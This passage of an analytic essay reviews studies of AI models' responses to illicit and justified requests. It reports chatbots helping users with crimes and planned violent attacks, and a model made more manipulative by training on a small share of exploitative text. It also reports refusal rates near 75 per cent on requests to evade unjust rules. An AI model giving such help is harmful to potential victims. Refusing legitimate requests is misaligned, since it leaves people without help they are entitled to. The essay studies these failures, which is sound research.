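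Suspicion alone probably doesn't explain this. Training on stories of exploitation also made the model's answers to other tests more manipulative and less well aligned, so it may have learned from the texts to behave like the users they described. Kumar and colleagues made a version of the texts that said as little as possible about how AI systems behave, and training on it still produced the belief that users are exploitative. The belief is therefore less likely to have come from stories about bad AI, but the model may still have been imitating bad people.

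Making 1 per cent of the training text exploitative was enough to clearly change what the model said about its users. AI companies publish reports on how criminals misuse their products, and later models may learn from those reports. A model that learns to overestimate the share of misusers will choose the wrong reply for a group of requesters even if the rest of its reasoning is sound.

### Helping with an evident wrong

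In *Large Language Models' Complicit Responses to Illicit Instructions across Socio-Legal Contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested requests in which the user's unlawful aim was apparent. They took scenarios from Chinese and American court judgments, rewrote them in the first person and added a request for help, such as advice on committing the offence or an excuse to use afterwards. This produced 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence.

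GPT-4o avoided giving unlawful help in only about 57 per cent of both the Chinese and the American cases. Among the other models, the figures ranged from 15 per cent for one version of Mistral's model on Chinese cases to 85 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B on American ones. A model can avoid helping with a crime and still give the user something of value. Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided unlawful help in the Chinese cases almost exactly as often as Llama, but it also warned users or suggested a better course in 83 per cent of them. Llama did so in about 1 per cent of cases.

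Wang and colleagues call unlawful help *complicit facilitation*. They use the term for any answer that gives guidance or support to an illicit request, whatever the model knows or intends, so it is closer to Lepora and Goodin's contribution than to their complicity. It is also rather broad, because helping someone to prepare an excuse after an offence need not make the offence more likely. (Defence lawyers help people explain themselves all the time.)

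The models gave more help with common, less serious offences such as illegal gambling than with violent crimes. They also gave more help to users who offered a deceptive justification or mentioned having a low-status job. A person's occupation can sometimes be relevant to what they need, but it is hard to see why it should entitle them to more help breaking the law. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to models in use in late 2026.

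CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ten popular chatbots on more serious crimes. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that they published the results on 11 March 2026. Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds* reports that the researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and asked questions that signalled an interest in violence, such as a school shooting or a political killing. They ran the test in late 2025 and collected more than 700 responses.

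Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful* reports that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped every time and Meta AI in 97 per cent of responses, while Claude discouraged the user in 76 per cent. DeepSeek ended one conversation about choosing a rifle by wishing the user happy shooting. Gizmodo cautioned that the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour, so they are better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

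The difficulty of guessing a stranger's aims can't explain these failures. Once the user has revealed a plan to attack a school, partial help usually serves no good purpose except to persuade him to stop or tell him where to get help.

### Refusing a justified request

Models can also go wrong in the opposite direction. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, April 2026) studied requests to get around rules that don't deserve obedience. For example, a tenant might want to evade a housing policy that discriminates against families, or a journalist might want to get past an authoritarian government's censors. The study used 1,290 artificial cases. Most involved a rule that was unjust, illegitimate, unfairly applied or open to a justified exception, and the rest involved a fair rule for comparison.

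Eighteen model versions from seven families failed to help in 75.4 per cent of the 19,430 responses about rules that did not deserve obedience. Even when requests did not call for information that could be dangerous in other hands, the models failed to help about 60 per cent of the time. They often discussed what was wrong with the rule but still declined.

This figure includes some partial answers. Pattison and colleagues counted a response as help only if it contained concrete advice for getting around the rule. Telling the tenant how to complain to a housing authority counted as a *deflection*, and so as a failure to help. They also designed the cases to force a choice between helping to break the rule and declining. This is a fair way to test whether models will ever help people break bad rules, but it may understate the value of partial help. The tenant might be better off with a successful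 complaint than with a way of hiding his children from the landlord, although the journalist probably has nobody to complain to.

Grok-4 helped with 58 per cent of the requests about bad rules, while the versions of GPT-5.4 helped with only 8 to 11 per cent. But Grok-4 also helped with 33.5 per cent of the requests about fair rules. Pattison and colleagues conclude that it is more permissive rather than more discerning, although the gap between its two rates is slightly wider than average.

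GPT-5.4 also had the highest utility on OpenSafeIntent. The two results are compatible, because the harmless users in OpenSafeIntent want something plainly allowed, while those in *Blind Refusal* have a good reason to break a rule. Together, they suggest that GPT-5.4 is better at following a content policy than at judging whether a purpose justifies the help.

### Fitting an answer to a purpose

The advice on protecting the diesel tank would score well on most of these tests. Suppose the model adds a paragraph on which brands of lock fail most often. If the grader considers this safe, the safe-completion reward gives the model no reason to leave it out, and a grader who likes thorough answers may score the response higher. The stepwise limit would exclude the paragraph if the keeper has already said which lock he uses, because it wouldn't help him and might help a thief choose a target.

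The reward limits how dangerous an answer may be and encourages as much help as possible within that limit. Help fitted to a purpose starts instead from what the purpose requires, which can be less than the limit allows. The doctor who certified that a prisoner had a weak heart left out the prisoner's fear of dying because his treatment did not require her to mention it, not because every mention of fear is dangerous.

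Sometimes a good purpose requires more help than the safety limit allows. If the lock jams during a cholera outbreak, the keeper may need the same instructions a thief would want. The stepwise limit requires someone to weigh the town's need for water against the risk of theft. Under the safe-completion reward, a low safety score keeps the reward low even when the need is urgent. OpenAI can partly solve this by setting different limits for vetted users, but the model may have no way to verify a need that is obvious to the keeper's neighbours.

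Answers that turned a risky request into a safer task were unsafe much less often than vague ones. This is the best evidence that a model can fit its help to a purpose, because to write such an answer it has to work out what an honest requester is probably trying to achieve. But Uppaal and colleagues graded these answers for safety and helpfulness without asking the requesters whether the new task was the one they needed. For example, advice on securing a tank is useless to a keeper who has lost his key and wants the tank open tonight, though it would be ideal if he were losing diesel.

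OpenSafeIntent could be extended to test this more directly, since each dual-use request already comes with notes on a plausible harmless use and a risk of misuse. A grader could mark each part of an answer as serving the harmless use, the misuse or both. The answer would then lose marks for the paragraph on brands of lock, even if a thief could have found that information elsewhere. It would also lose marks for leaving out how to check the level of the tank, which the keeper needs to know to tell whether the thefts have stopped.
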